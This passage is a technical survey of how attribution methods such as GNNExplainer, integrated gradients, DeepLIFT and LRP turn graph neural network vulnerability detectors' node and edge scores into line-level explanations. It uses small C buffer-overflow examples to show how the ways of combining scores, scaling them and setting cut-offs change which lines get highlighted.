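# Line-level explanations of graph neural network vulnerability detectors: attribution methods, their failures and how they are tested

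## Graph-based vulnerability detectors and their explanations

A graph-based vulnerability detector is a machine-learning model that takes source code as a graph and estimates the probability that the code contains a security flaw. It uses a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node from the node itself and its neighbours. Most of these detectors analyse one function at a time and return a single probability, without indicating which line is at fault. Researchers therefore apply explainers to trained detectors. These methods score the graph's nodes or edges by their importance to a particular prediction, so that a developer can start reading at the highest-scoring lines. How much this helps depends both on whether those lines drove the prediction and on whether they contain the flaw.

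Ganz (2023), in *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning*, illustrates a common kind of flaw with a function that copies a string. A version with other names looks like this:

```c
1  char *duplicate(const char *text) {
2      char *out;
3      out = malloc(strlen(text));
4      strcpy(out, text);
5      return out;
6  }
```

C marks the end of a string with a zero byte. `strlen` doesn't count this byte, but `strcpy` copies it. For the text "abc", line 3 therefore reserves three bytes and line 4 writes four, the last of them outside the reserved memory. A good detector would give this function a high probability of being vulnerable, say 0.9, and output nothing else.

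A programmer can quickly find the missing byte in six lines of code, but real functions are harder. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses one from the video library FFmpeg, in which a web server can supply a negative size for a block of data. The program parses the size, uses it to calculate how much to write, and a few steps later overruns a buffer. A developer who knows only that the function is vulnerable has to trace the variables back from the write to where a sign check is missing.

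### Code graphs

A tool such as the open-source program Joern has to turn `duplicate` into a graph before a network can process it. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) defines the usual kinds of graph.

An abstract syntax tree shows the code's grammatical structure. For line 3, the top node is an assignment, and its children are the variable `out` and the call to `malloc`. Below `malloc` is the call to `strlen`, and below that is `text`. In a control-flow graph, the nodes are statements and conditions, and the edges show the order in which they can run. For `duplicate`, this graph is a single chain from line 2 to line 5, which an `if` would split into two paths. A data-flow graph links the place where a variable is set to the place where it is used, so `out` has an edge from line 3 to line 4.

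The program dependence graph has two kinds of edge. Data dependence edges run from a statement that sets a value to a statement that uses it, and control dependence edges run from a condition to the statements whose execution depends on it. The code property graph, which Yamaguchi and colleagues developed for finding vulnerabilities, merges the syntax tree, the control-flow graph and the program dependence graph into one graph, so a node can have edges of several types.

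The case for merging syntax trees, control flow and data flow comes from earlier work in which experts wrote vulnerability patterns by hand. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) reports that patterns over syntax trees alone find only insecure arguments. Adding control flow lets them also find resource leaks and some use-after-free vulnerabilities. With data flow added too, patterns can describe most types of vulnerability. The two exceptions are race conditions, which depend on behaviour at run time, and design errors, which nobody can recognise without knowing what the program was supposed to do.

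Graphs also suit vulnerability detection because a flaw is often a relation between lines. Neither line 3 nor line 4 of `duplicate` is wrong by itself, since reserving `strlen(text)` bytes would be fine if line 4 copied the characters without the zero byte. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) describe a test program that reserves 10 bytes where it needs room for 10 integers, and then copies 10 integers into them. They encode the flaw as the data-dependence edge between the allocation and the copy. A line-level explanation has to convert such an edge back into separate lines.

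### From graph to verdict

Each node $v$ starts with a vector $h_v^{(0)}$ that describes its content. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, build it from two parts in their detector ReVeal: a code for the node's type, such as "call statement", and a numerical representation of the code fragment at that node, which they obtain from the word-embedding method word2vec. The network then updates all the vectors in rounds, or layers. In the notation of Chu and colleagues, slightly adapted, layer $l$ does two things for every node:

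$$m_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{Aggregate}\big(\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{Update}\big(m_v^{(l)},\, h_v^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and the procedure is called message passing. Networks differ mainly in their choice of the two functions. A graph convolutional network sums the neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a non-linear function. A gated graph neural network passes the sum through a gated recurrent unit, whose learned weights determine how much of the old vector to keep.

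After $L$ layers, a node's vector can depend on anything within $L$ edges of it. Ganz and colleagues report six rounds for the detector Devign and eight for ReVeal, which can cover most of the graph in a function as short as `duplicate`. The final vector at the `strcpy` node therefore contains information from the `malloc` node, the `strlen` node and others. This lets the network detect a flaw that spans two lines, but it also makes a large value at one node weak evidence that the node's own line matters.

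Next comes the readout, which reduces all the node vectors to one vector for the whole graph. ReVeal adds them up, and other detectors take the mean. A classifier, usually a small ordinary neural network (a multilayer perceptron, MLP), turns that vector into probabilities for the two classes, with $c = 1$ for vulnerable and $c = 0$ for not vulnerable:

$$h_G = \sum_{v \in V} h_v^{(L)}$$

$$P(c \mid G) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(h_G)\big)$$

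Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one function with label $y$ and predicted probability $p = P(1 \mid G)$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

The label $y$ belongs to the function. No term in the loss refers to the label of a node or a line. A simplified classifier shows what this leaves open. Suppose the last step is linear, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The score before conversion to a probability is then

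$$w^\top h_G + b = \sum_{v \in V} w^\top h_v^{(L)} + b,$$

a sum of one contribution per node. A total of 4 can come from a contribution of 4 at the `strcpy` node and nothing elsewhere, or from 0.2 at each of twenty nodes, most of them irrelevant to the overflow. The loss is identical. Training rewards the right total for the function, and where the total comes from depends on whatever regularities happened to separate the two classes in the training data.

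### Four detectors, and where they stand in 2026

Studies of explanations repeatedly use the same four detectors. Devign, by Zhou and colleagues, classifies whole functions. Its graph combines the syntax tree, control flow and data flow, and adds edges between neighbouring tokens in the source text. The model is a gated graph network whose readout uses convolutions and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest values) instead of the plain sum used in other detectors.

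ReVeal also applies a gated graph network to functions, but it uses the code property graph. After the summation, Chakraborty and colleagues add another network, which they train to push vulnerable and harmless examples apart.

*Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) introduces IVDetect, which represents a function as a program dependence graph with one node per statement and classifies it with a graph convolutional network. Li and colleagues describe distinguishing known vulnerable statements from their context during training, but the network still classifies the function as a whole. To get statement-level explanations, they apply GNNExplainer, a general-purpose explainer for graph neural networks.

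DeepWuKong classifies slices of a program. According to *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), it starts from statements that could trigger a vulnerability, gathers the code connected to them, across function boundaries where necessary, and feeds the slice's dependence graph to a graph convolutional network. Slicing therefore does part of the narrowing-down before any explainer runs.

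None of the four is recent. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift in research from recurrent and graph networks to large language models, which can produce a vulnerable snippet or a description in prose where the older detectors gave only a label or a score. In *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that graph detectors are less accurate than language models. They report that their own graph model comes close at about a hundredth of the size, small enough for the modest machines on which companies compile and test software, though they compare it with language models from an earlier benchmark. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving language models syntax trees and other code graphs as text,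 once with the identifiers and once with only the shape of the graph. Changing the model still leaves open what its verdicts are based on. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of vulnerable functions with those of their repaired versions. Four fine-tuned code models, including CodeBERT, gave the repaired version the higher vulnerability score in more than half the pairs. Bian and colleagues attribute this mainly to length, because repairs usually make a function longer and the models give longer functions higher vulnerability scores.

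### Datasets, triggering lines and fixing lines

Three collections of C and C++ code supply most of the material. One is SARD, the Software Assurance Reference Dataset of the US standards institute NIST, in which Farmer and colleagues count more than 450,000 test cases in several languages. The cases range from small artificial programs to production software. Many pair a flawed program with its repaired version, and Das and colleagues note that comments in the code mark the flaw and the fix.

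Big-Vul, which some papers call "Fan" after its first author, contains over 10,000 vulnerable functions from real open-source projects and the patches that fixed them. The vulnerabilities are listed in the public CVE database, in entries from 2002 to 2019.

Zhou and colleagues built the Devign dataset, which shares its name with the detector, from the history of four C projects. They searched for changes whose descriptions contained security-related keywords, and a team of security specialists then decided by hand which changes fixed a vulnerability. The work took around 600 person-hours. Only the data from FFmpeg and QEMU became public. It contains 22,361 functions, about 45% of them vulnerable, which is a far higher share than in ordinary code. The labels apply only to whole functions, so researchers can use the dataset to train a detector but not to check whether an explainer found the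 right line.

Even where line labels exist, "the right line" can mean either the triggering line, where the fault takes effect, or a fixing line, which the repair changes. In `duplicate`, the triggering line is 4, where `strcpy` writes past the end of the buffer, and the fixing line is 3, which should reserve `strlen(text) + 1` bytes. Cheng and colleagues give an example from SARD in which the two are further apart. Lines 3 to 5 reserve and fill a 50-byte buffer, and line 9, the triggering line, copies 99 bytes out of it. The repaired version enlarges the buffer to 100 bytes, so lines 3 to 5 are the fixing lines.

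In that pair, the triggering line is identical before and after the repair. Cheng and colleagues observe that triggering lines in general occur in both vulnerable and safe code, whereas the fixing lines differ. A detector that has learned to distinguish vulnerable programs from their repaired versions must rely on the fixing lines, either directly or through neighbouring nodes that receive messages from them. An accurate explanation of such a detector might therefore highlight lines 3 to 5 and omit the triggering line.

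Some repairs leave nothing to highlight in the old code because they add lines that the vulnerable version lacks. In a Linux driver that Li and colleagues use as their main example, the program reads the same data from the user twice, and another thread can change it in between. Part of the repair is a new check that the sizes still match. For Big-Vul, Cheng and colleagues follow IVDetect's convention and count the deleted lines, along with lines linked by data or control dependence, as vulnerable. Big-Vul has no labels for triggering lines, and errors in tracing the vulnerable statements from the patches add to the uncertainty.

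In tests by Cheng and colleagues, most detectors reached F1 scores above 90% on SARD (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities found), but all of them did much worse on Big-Vul. Since an explainer only explains the detector it is applied to, results from SARD may be a poor guide to real projects.

### Faithfulness and agreement with the vulnerability

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the detector used to reach its prediction. It agrees with the vulnerability if the highlighted lines match the real defect, regardless of what the detector used. An explanation can have one property without the other. Cheng and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the two properties "descriptive accuracy" and "relevancy".

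An explanation that is faithful to the detector can easily be mistaken for one that locates the vulnerability. Li and colleagues look for a small part of the graph on which the detector gives nearly the same score as on the whole graph, which is a criterion of faithfulness. They then present the statements in that part as the ones relevant to the vulnerability. This step is sound only if the detector's prediction depended on the vulnerability.

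Suppose it did not. Suppose `duplicate` also contained the harmless declaration `int rc = 0;`, and that variables called `rc` appeared mostly in functions labelled vulnerable in the training data. A detector could lower its loss by learning the name. It would then flag `duplicate` correctly, since the function does contain an overflow, but renaming `rc` would make the score drop sharply even though line 3 still reserves one byte too few. A faithful explanation of this verdict would highlight the declaration of `rc`, which shows a researcher what the detector relies on but doesn't help a developer repair the function. An explanation that highlighted lines 3 and 4 would help the developer but misrepresent how the detector reached its verdict.

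A faithful explanation can match the labelled lines by chance. If the suspicious name had been `out`, the explanation would have marked the places where `out` occurs, including lines 3 and 4. It would have counted as a success when compared with the labelled lines, although the detector's prediction did not depend on string lengths.

How much identifier names can affect a detector depends on what its nodes contain. IVDetect splits the names of variables and methods into parts and turns the parts into vectors. DeepWuKong first replaces names with neutral symbols such as VAR1. Das and colleagues say ReVeal does the same, but Chakraborty and colleagues' description of ReVeal mentions only an embedding of the code fragment. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) shows that names can matter in practice. Renaming the identifiers in the test code made a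 detector without a graph worse at ranking vulnerable functions.

Variable names can change the graph a detector receives. In *Pre-Model Representation Failures in GNN-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Hondi, Nwishienyi and colleagues (2026) examined a detector for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. The detector looks for reentrancy, a flaw in which the contract pays out before it reduces the recipient's balance, so the recipient can call back in and withdraw again. Its graph-building tool searches the code for variable names from a fixed list of 47 entries. Hondi and colleagues wrote four contracts with the same flaw but different names for the balance. The graph had five nodes and three edges when the balance was named `balances[msg.sender]`, which is on the list, but three nodes and one edge when it was named `ledger[owner]`.

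This dependence on names comes from the graph builder rather than from the network's training. An explainer that scores nodes could at best point to a node that exists because its name is on the list. It cannot reveal the list or the missing nodes. The experiment compared graphs and did not test how changing a name affects the detector's verdict. In a separate test, Hondi and colleagues found an exploitable contract that the detector labelled safe, which they attribute to a missing edge in the contract's graph.

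Most real explanations fall somewhere between highlighting a variable's name and highlighting the exact line of the defect. Chakraborty and colleagues show an FFmpeg function with its flaw on line 20. A graph detector correctly flagged the function, and the nodes with the highest activation values, which the researchers took as a measure of importance, were on lines 3, 7 and 19. All three lines share variables with line 20. The researchers read this as a sign that the detector had picked up the relevant dependencies, and it may well have, but a strict comparison with the faulty line would count the explanation as a miss.

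Cheng and colleagues report two cases that are harder to interpret. ReVeal correctly flagged a function in the network tool tcpdump and another in the download tool curl. The fix in tcpdump replaces one bounds check with another, and the fix in curl changes `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. In both cases, all five explainers tested failed to mark the line that the fix changed, and they also disagreed with one another. ReVeal may have used those lines and the explainers missed them, in which case the explainers need work. Or ReVeal may have flagged the functions for some other reason that at least one explainer reported accurately, in which case a better explainer would only confirm that the detector is at fault. The highlighted lines alone are not enough to tell which happened. The disagreement suggests that some of the five explainers misdescribe the detector, but it does not identify which.

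## From node and edge scores to line scores

Explainers for graph networks score parts of the code graph rather than lines of code. *SliceLocator* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups them by whether they score edges, nodes or walks (the routes that messages take from node to node through the network's layers). Researchers then convert these scores into line scores by rules they choose themselves, so two studies can run the same explainer on the same detector and still show a developer different lines.

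A function of six lines is small enough to follow the conversion by hand. It copies two names into buffers of 16 bytes each:

```c
1  void store(const char *first, const char *last) {
2      char a[16], b[16];
3      if (first && last) {
4          strcpy(a, first);
5          strcpy(b, last); }
6  }
```

Neither call to `strcpy` checks the length of its input, so a name of 16 or more characters overflows the buffer on line 4 or line 5. The `if`, which spans lines 3 to 5, tests only that both names exist.

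### From edges and walks to nodes

GNNExplainer and other explainers that score edges need an extra step at the start. Most nodes have several edges, and some rule has to combine the scores. The simplest is to add them. Ganz, Rall and colleagues, in *Hunting for Truth*, instead give each node the harmonic mean of its edge scores $e_1, \dots, e_n$:

$$r_v = \frac{n}{1/e_1 + \dots + 1/e_n}$$

Summing edge scores and taking their harmonic mean can rank nodes differently. A node with edge scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has a sum of 1.0 and a harmonic mean of 0.18. A node with two edge scores of 0.3 has a sum of 0.6 and a harmonic mean of 0.3, so it ranks below the first node by sum but above it by harmonic mean.

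Ganz and colleagues had used the harmonic mean in the opposite direction in 2021, to get edge scores from node scores, reasoning that an edge matters only if both its ends matter to a similar degree. That makes sense for an edge, which has exactly two ends, but is harder to defend for a node, which can have many edges. In `duplicate`, the overflow lies in the relation between the allocation and the copy. If an explainer gave the edge between them 0.9 and gave 0.05 to each of two syntax edges at each end, the harmonic mean would give both nodes only about 0.07. A sum has the opposite weakness, since a node can score highly simply because it has many edges.

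For explainers that score walks, Ganz and colleagues pass the scores on to the nodes along each walk. This discards the order of the nodes, which might have shown how data reaches a dangerous call.

Gradient methods score each component of a node's vector separately, so they also require a choice of how to combine those scores into one number. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), which deals with words in text, compares two common methods for component scores $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the mean and the $L_2$ norm, $\sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2}$. For a vector with component scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the mean is 0 and the norm is about 0.71, so the same node can look irrelevant or important depending on the method.

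### From nodes to lines

IVDetect and DeepWuKong use dependence graphs with one node per statement, so selected nodes map directly to statements. Li and colleagues treat the subgraph that GNNExplainer selects as a set of statements. Chu and colleagues select eight edges and mark every statement in the resulting subgraph with 1 and all others with 0. The marked statements are not ranked, and their number varies with how the edges connect. Eight edges touch nine statements if they form a single chain and sixteen if no two share an endpoint.

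The graphs of Devign and ReVeal include the syntax tree, so line 4 of `store` has one node for the call and more for its arguments, while the function node covers all six lines. Ganz and colleagues report a median of 333 nodes and 1,132 edges per graph for ReVeal's data. The same number of top nodes can therefore cover different numbers of lines in different kinds of graph. Cheng and colleagues take the top 1, 3, 5 or 7 nodes for all four detectors. Three nodes are three statements in IVDetect, but in ReVeal they could be the call on line 4 and its two arguments, all on the same line.

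To rank lines, researchers have to combine the scores of everything on each line. For detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens, they commonly add the token scores. *StagedVulBERT* (2024) describes how the detector LineVul does this with attention scores (weights that the model computes between tokens), and Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) also add token scores in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*. Sums favour long lines. *SPLASH* (2026), which looks for security errors in generated code, calculates the size of this effect for whole programs. If each token's score contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and negative scores count as zero, the noise no longer cancels out and adds about $0.4\sigma$ per token. By the same arithmetic, noise would add about $8\sigma$ to the score of a line with 20 nodes,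 but only $1.6\sigma$ to that of a line with four.

Taking the highest score on the line avoids this. In *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, Smytzek and Zeller (2026) chose the maximum so that many weak signals could not add up to a strong one. They rank lines by comparing passing and failing test runs, and some of their signals describe a whole branch, loop or function and so apply to all its lines. In their tests on 310 Python bugs, a faulty line came first in 16.1% to 16.5% of cases, whether they used the maximum, the sum or the mean. But random scores did at least as well as the learned ones, and no combining rule can do much with scores that carry so little information about the fault.

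Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, found that ranking lines by their highest token score worked better than ranking them by the average. Their model scores the tokens of a faulty program, and a language model then revises the program at the top-ranked lines. Using the highest score led to correct programs for 65.1% of the tasks in one benchmark and 69.7% in another, against 59.4% and 62.5% with the average. The model was trained to pick out a single faulty token, so averaging probably dilutes its signal with the harmless tokens on the same line. The same could happen with a graph explainer that puts most of its weight on one node per line.

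### Why high-level nodes collect relevance

Nodes that span many lines cause more trouble because they tend to score highly. Ganz and colleagues found that both general-purpose and graph-specific explainers assigned the largest share of relevance to the root nodes of the syntax tree. In one of their examples, a seven-line program reads input of any length into a 40-byte buffer. PGExplainer, which scores edges, correctly marked the statement that reads the input, but it assigned about as much relevance to the root node.

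They attribute this to message passing, which brings information from most of `store` into the function node, so a high score for that node may be due to the calls to `strcpy`.

The number of neighbours a node has may also affect its score. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) proves, under certain assumptions, that nodes with more edges have more influence on training, though the proof is for networks that classify single nodes. How much explanations favour such nodes depends on the explainer. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), a study of biological networks, the gradient method integrated gradients concentrated its scores around highly connected nodes, but GNNExplainer did not. Scores from most methods peaked one step away from the central node.

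Ganz and colleagues also checked whether the detectors relied on the root nodes by removing these nodes and measuring accuracy again. Accuracy fell by 8% for BGNN4VD, a detector for Java code, by 5% for ReVeal and by 0% for Devign. They take this as a hint that the explanations focus on the top nodes while the detectors do not.

The result for Devign is weak support because the version tested was right only 56% of the time and had little accuracy to lose. ReVeal's fall may matter more than it seems, because its accuracy started at 85% and ended below what a detector would score by calling every function safe. That score is about 82%, since ReVeal's precision and recall imply that about 18% of the test functions were vulnerable. ReVeal may therefore have used the root nodes after all. Whether or not it did, highlighting a root node doesn't help a developer find the flaw.

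Ganz, Rall and colleagues correct for the accumulation when they convert node scores into target lines for a program that searches for crashes. They record the first and last line of each node, walk through the syntax tree from the root to the leaves, and divide each node's score $r_v$ by the number of lines the node spans. Every line then receives the sum of these shares:

$$s(\ell) = \sum_{v \,:\, \ell \in \mathrm{span}(v)} \frac{r_v}{|\mathrm{span}(v)|}$$

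Suppose an explainer scores the function node of `store` at 0.6, the `if` node at 0.3, the call on line 4 at 0.3, and everything else at 0. The function node contributes 0.6/6 = 0.1 to every line, the `if` node contributes 0.3/3 = 0.1 to each of lines 3 to 5, and the call contributes all 0.3 to line 4.

| Line | Score without division | Score with division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
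| 1, 2 and 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The order is the same in both columns, but line 4 has five times the score of line 1 with division and twice the score without it. The order changes if the explainer also gives 0.2 to the declaration on line 2. Line 2 then has 0.8 without division, which keeps it behind lines 3 and 5, but 0.3 with division, which puts it ahead of them. Line 5, a real overflow, then drops from joint second place to joint third.

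Other combining rules do badly on the original three scores. Taking the maximum without division gives all six lines the same score, 0.6. Averaging the non-zero scores puts lines 1, 2 and 6 first with 0.6 and line 4 last with 0.4.

Dividing by span, however, makes line scores depend on layout. If a programmer breaks the call on line 4 over two lines, each gets about 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though the program does the same thing. *SPLASH* avoids overlapping spans by separating the header of a compound statement from its body, so that each line belongs to exactly one unit. Such a rule prevents double counting but doesn't correct for relevance that has already collected at the top. With the node scores above, it would rank the function's header first, with 0.6.

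### Negative scores, scaling and the cut-off

Some explainers give negative scores to code that lowers the detector's predicted probability of a vulnerability, as a bounds check might. If one line has two nodes that score 0.5 and −0.4, and another has a single node that scores 0.3, adding the scores gives 0.1 and 0.3, so the second line ranks higher. *SPLASH* sets negative token scores to zero. Applied to these nodes, that rule would give 0.5 and 0.3, so the first line would rank higher. Adding absolute values would give 0.9 and 0.3, but it would also rank a bounds check as highly as a flaw with an equally large effect.

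Ganz, Rall and colleagues treat a negative line score as a sign that the code is safe, and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. Pintore and colleagues also rescale, because different explainers produce scores of very different sizes. Rescaling finished line scores doesn't change their order, but rescaling node scores before adding them can change how the lines rank. If the node scores run from −0.2 to 0.8, shifting them to the range from 0 to 1 turns a neutral 0 into 0.2. A line with six neutral nodes then scores 1.2 and outranks a line whose only node has the top score of 1.

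In their 2021 study, Ganz and colleagues used a scaling that avoids this. When a graph has both positive and negative node scores, with highest value $x_{\max}$ and lowest value $x_{\min}$, they replace each score $x$ by

$$\frac{(x_{\max}-x_{\min})\,x}{(x_{\max}+x_{\min})\,x-2\,x_{\max}x_{\min}},$$

which sends the highest score to 1 and the lowest to −1 and leaves 0 where it is.

Highlighting lines also requires a cutoff. Ganz and colleagues took the top 10% of nodes, which is about 33 in a median ReVeal graph. Ganz, Rall and colleagues used a fixed ten lines per function to limit manual checking. Ten lines cover all of `store` but only a small part of a long function.

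The cut-off on the number of statements in an explanation has a large effect on reported accuracy. Li and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it contained at least one statement that the repair changed or that was linked to code the repair added. GNNExplainer's explanations were correct in 5% of cases when limited to one statement, 67% with five and 73% with ten. They made five the default.

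A cut-off can also fall between tied lines. Lines 3 and 5 of `store` have equal scores, so a list of two lines contains either the harmless `if` or the second overflow, depending on how the software sorts equal values. Smytzek and Zeller average their top-ranked results over 10,000 random orderings of tied lines so that a line's position in the file doesn't decide the outcome.

### What a line score does not mean

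Dividing by the highest line score gives line 4 of `store` a score of 1 and line 5 a score of 0.4, or 0.75 without the span correction. These scores are not probabilities that a line is vulnerable, since both lines overflow whenever the names are long enough. The top line of every function gets 1, even in a function that the detector classifies as safe, so scores from different functions are not comparable. Converting the scores to probabilities would require calibrating them against labelled lines.

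Nor do the line scores show whether the explainer described the detector correctly. A toy detector for `store` makes this easy to check:

$$f = \min(1,\; x_4 + x_5)$$

Here $x_4$ is 1 if the call on line 4 is present and 0 if it is missing, and $x_5$ is the same for line 5. A score above 0.5 means "vulnerable". The function scores 1 if at least one of the calls is present and 0 if both are missing. Since the formula treats the two calls alike, the node scores above, with 0.3 for one call and nothing for the other, would misdescribe this detector. No rule for converting node scores to line scores could reliably correct this, because the node scores for the two calls already differ.

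Scoring lines directly would not solve the problem either. In one experiment, Cheng, Wang and colleagues mask one line at a time and use the change in the detector's probability as that line's score. With the toy detector, masking only line 4 or only line 5 leaves $f$ at 1 because the other line is still there, so both lines would score 0.

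## Gradient and decomposition methods

Masking a line shows how the detector's output changes without it, but not how the network computes that output. Gradient and decomposition methods use the network's weights as well as its output. Gradient methods calculate how the score would respond to small changes in each node's vector. Decomposition methods divide the score into shares and pass them back through the layers to the nodes. Neither works for someone who can only submit code to a detector and read the result.

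Most of these methods come from image recognition, where the input is a grid of pixels. For a code graph, the input is each node's initial vector, $x_v = h_v^{(0)}$. In the formulas below, $f$ is the detector's score for the class "vulnerable".

### Gradients and averages of gradients

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_v$ has one number for each component of a node's vector, namely the rate at which $f$ changes when that component changes slightly. Deep-learning software calculates it for all nodes at once, in a single backward pass through the network. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses the squared length of the gradient as the node's score:

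$$s_v = \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}\right\|^2$$

This assumes that the nodes that could easily change the verdict also produced it. The assumption fails for the toy detector for `store`, $f = \min(1, x_4 + x_5)$. With both calls present, $x_4 + x_5$ is 2, and lowering it to 1.99 leaves $f$ at its cap of 1, so the gradient is zero for both calls.

Gradient times input multiplies each component of the gradient by the component itself and adds up the products:

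$$s_v = \sum_k x_{v,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{v,k}}$$

In a linear model, each product is exactly what that input adds to the score. A deep network is at best approximately linear, and only close to the given input. In the toy detector, the product for both calls is still zero, since one times zero is zero.

SmoothGrad deals with gradients that jump around. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with its own random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

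$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\big(x + \varepsilon_i\big), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Ganz and colleagues used 50 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.15$ for code graphs. These settings would not help with the toy detector, because the noise would have to push $x_4 + x_5$ below 1, which happens about once in a million copies. With $\sigma = 1$, the sum falls below 1 in 24% of copies, so each call would score about 0.24.

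Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ runs over the components of all the node vectors, and a node's score is the sum over its own components. For the toy detector, the baseline sets both inputs to zero. At a fraction $\alpha$ along the path, both inputs equal $\alpha$ and the detector's score is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each call is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5 and each call scores 0.5.

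The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the detector's output for the input and for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually give a total within 5% of the correct one, and they advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

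### Scores from the last layer

Class activation mapping (CAM) ignores the early layers. For a linear classifier after a sum readout, it uses each node's contribution to the total as that node's score:

$$s_v = w^\top h_v^{(L)}$$

ReVeal has several layers after the readout, so there is no single $w$ to use. GradCAM replaces it with a gradient and therefore works with any differentiable classifier:

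$$s_v = \sum_k h_{v,k}^{(L)}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{v,k}^{(L)}}$$

In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted both methods from image networks. The usual image version first averages the gradient over all positions, which makes no difference with a sum readout because every node's final vector has the same gradient. Both methods assume that a node's final vector still describes that node's own code.

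### Passing the score back

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares every neuron's value with its value on a reference input. Suppose a neuron's input differs from the reference by $\Delta x$ and its output by $\Delta y$. The simplest rule, called Rescale, passes contributions back through that neuron with the multiplier

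$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

in place of the gradient. The multipliers of successive layers combine as gradients do, so one backward pass is enough.

The toy detector is equivalent to a small network that computes $1 - \max(0, z)$ with $z = 1 - x_4 - x_5$. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same kind of network to show why gradients fail. From a zero reference to the actual input, $z$ falls from 1 to −1 and $\max(0,z)$ falls from 1 to 0, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is one half. Each call lowers $z$ by 1, so DeepLIFT attributes 0.5 of the rise in $f$ to each. Integrated gradients gives the same values but needs repeated steps.

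One objection to DeepLIFT is that its scores depend on how a network calculates its output. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that agree on every input:

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. DeepLIFT could therefore highlight different lines for two detectors that make the same prediction on every function.

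Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron $j$ has value $h_j$ and reaches neuron $k$ through weight $w_{jk}$, its relevance is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{h_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} h_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

In a graph network, neuron $k$ receives input from its own node and from neighbouring nodes, so relevance moves back along the edges, against the direction of the messages, until it reaches the input vectors. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if no constant terms absorb any of it. The denominator can come close to zero when positive and negative inputs nearly balance, so the $\epsilon$-rule adds a small constant to it. Ganz and colleagues used this rule because it worked better in their tests than one that weights positive and negative parts separately.

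DeepLIFT and LRP need a rule for every operation in the network. Shrikumar and colleagues list recurrent networks and "max" operations as open questions, but Devign and ReVeal update their nodes with gated recurrent units, and Devign's readout uses max-pooling. Cheng and colleagues could run DeepLIFT on graph detectors because later researchers had extended it to graph models.

LRP adds up everything that arrives at a node, whatever route it took. GNN-LRP, by Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, keeps the routes apart. A walk has one node for each layer and may stay at the same node for several layers. Let capital letters stand for nodes, small letters for neurons within them, and $\lambda_{JK}$ for the weight of the edge between nodes $J$ and $K$. For a graph convolutional network, the rule is

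$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;R_{kL\ldots}$$

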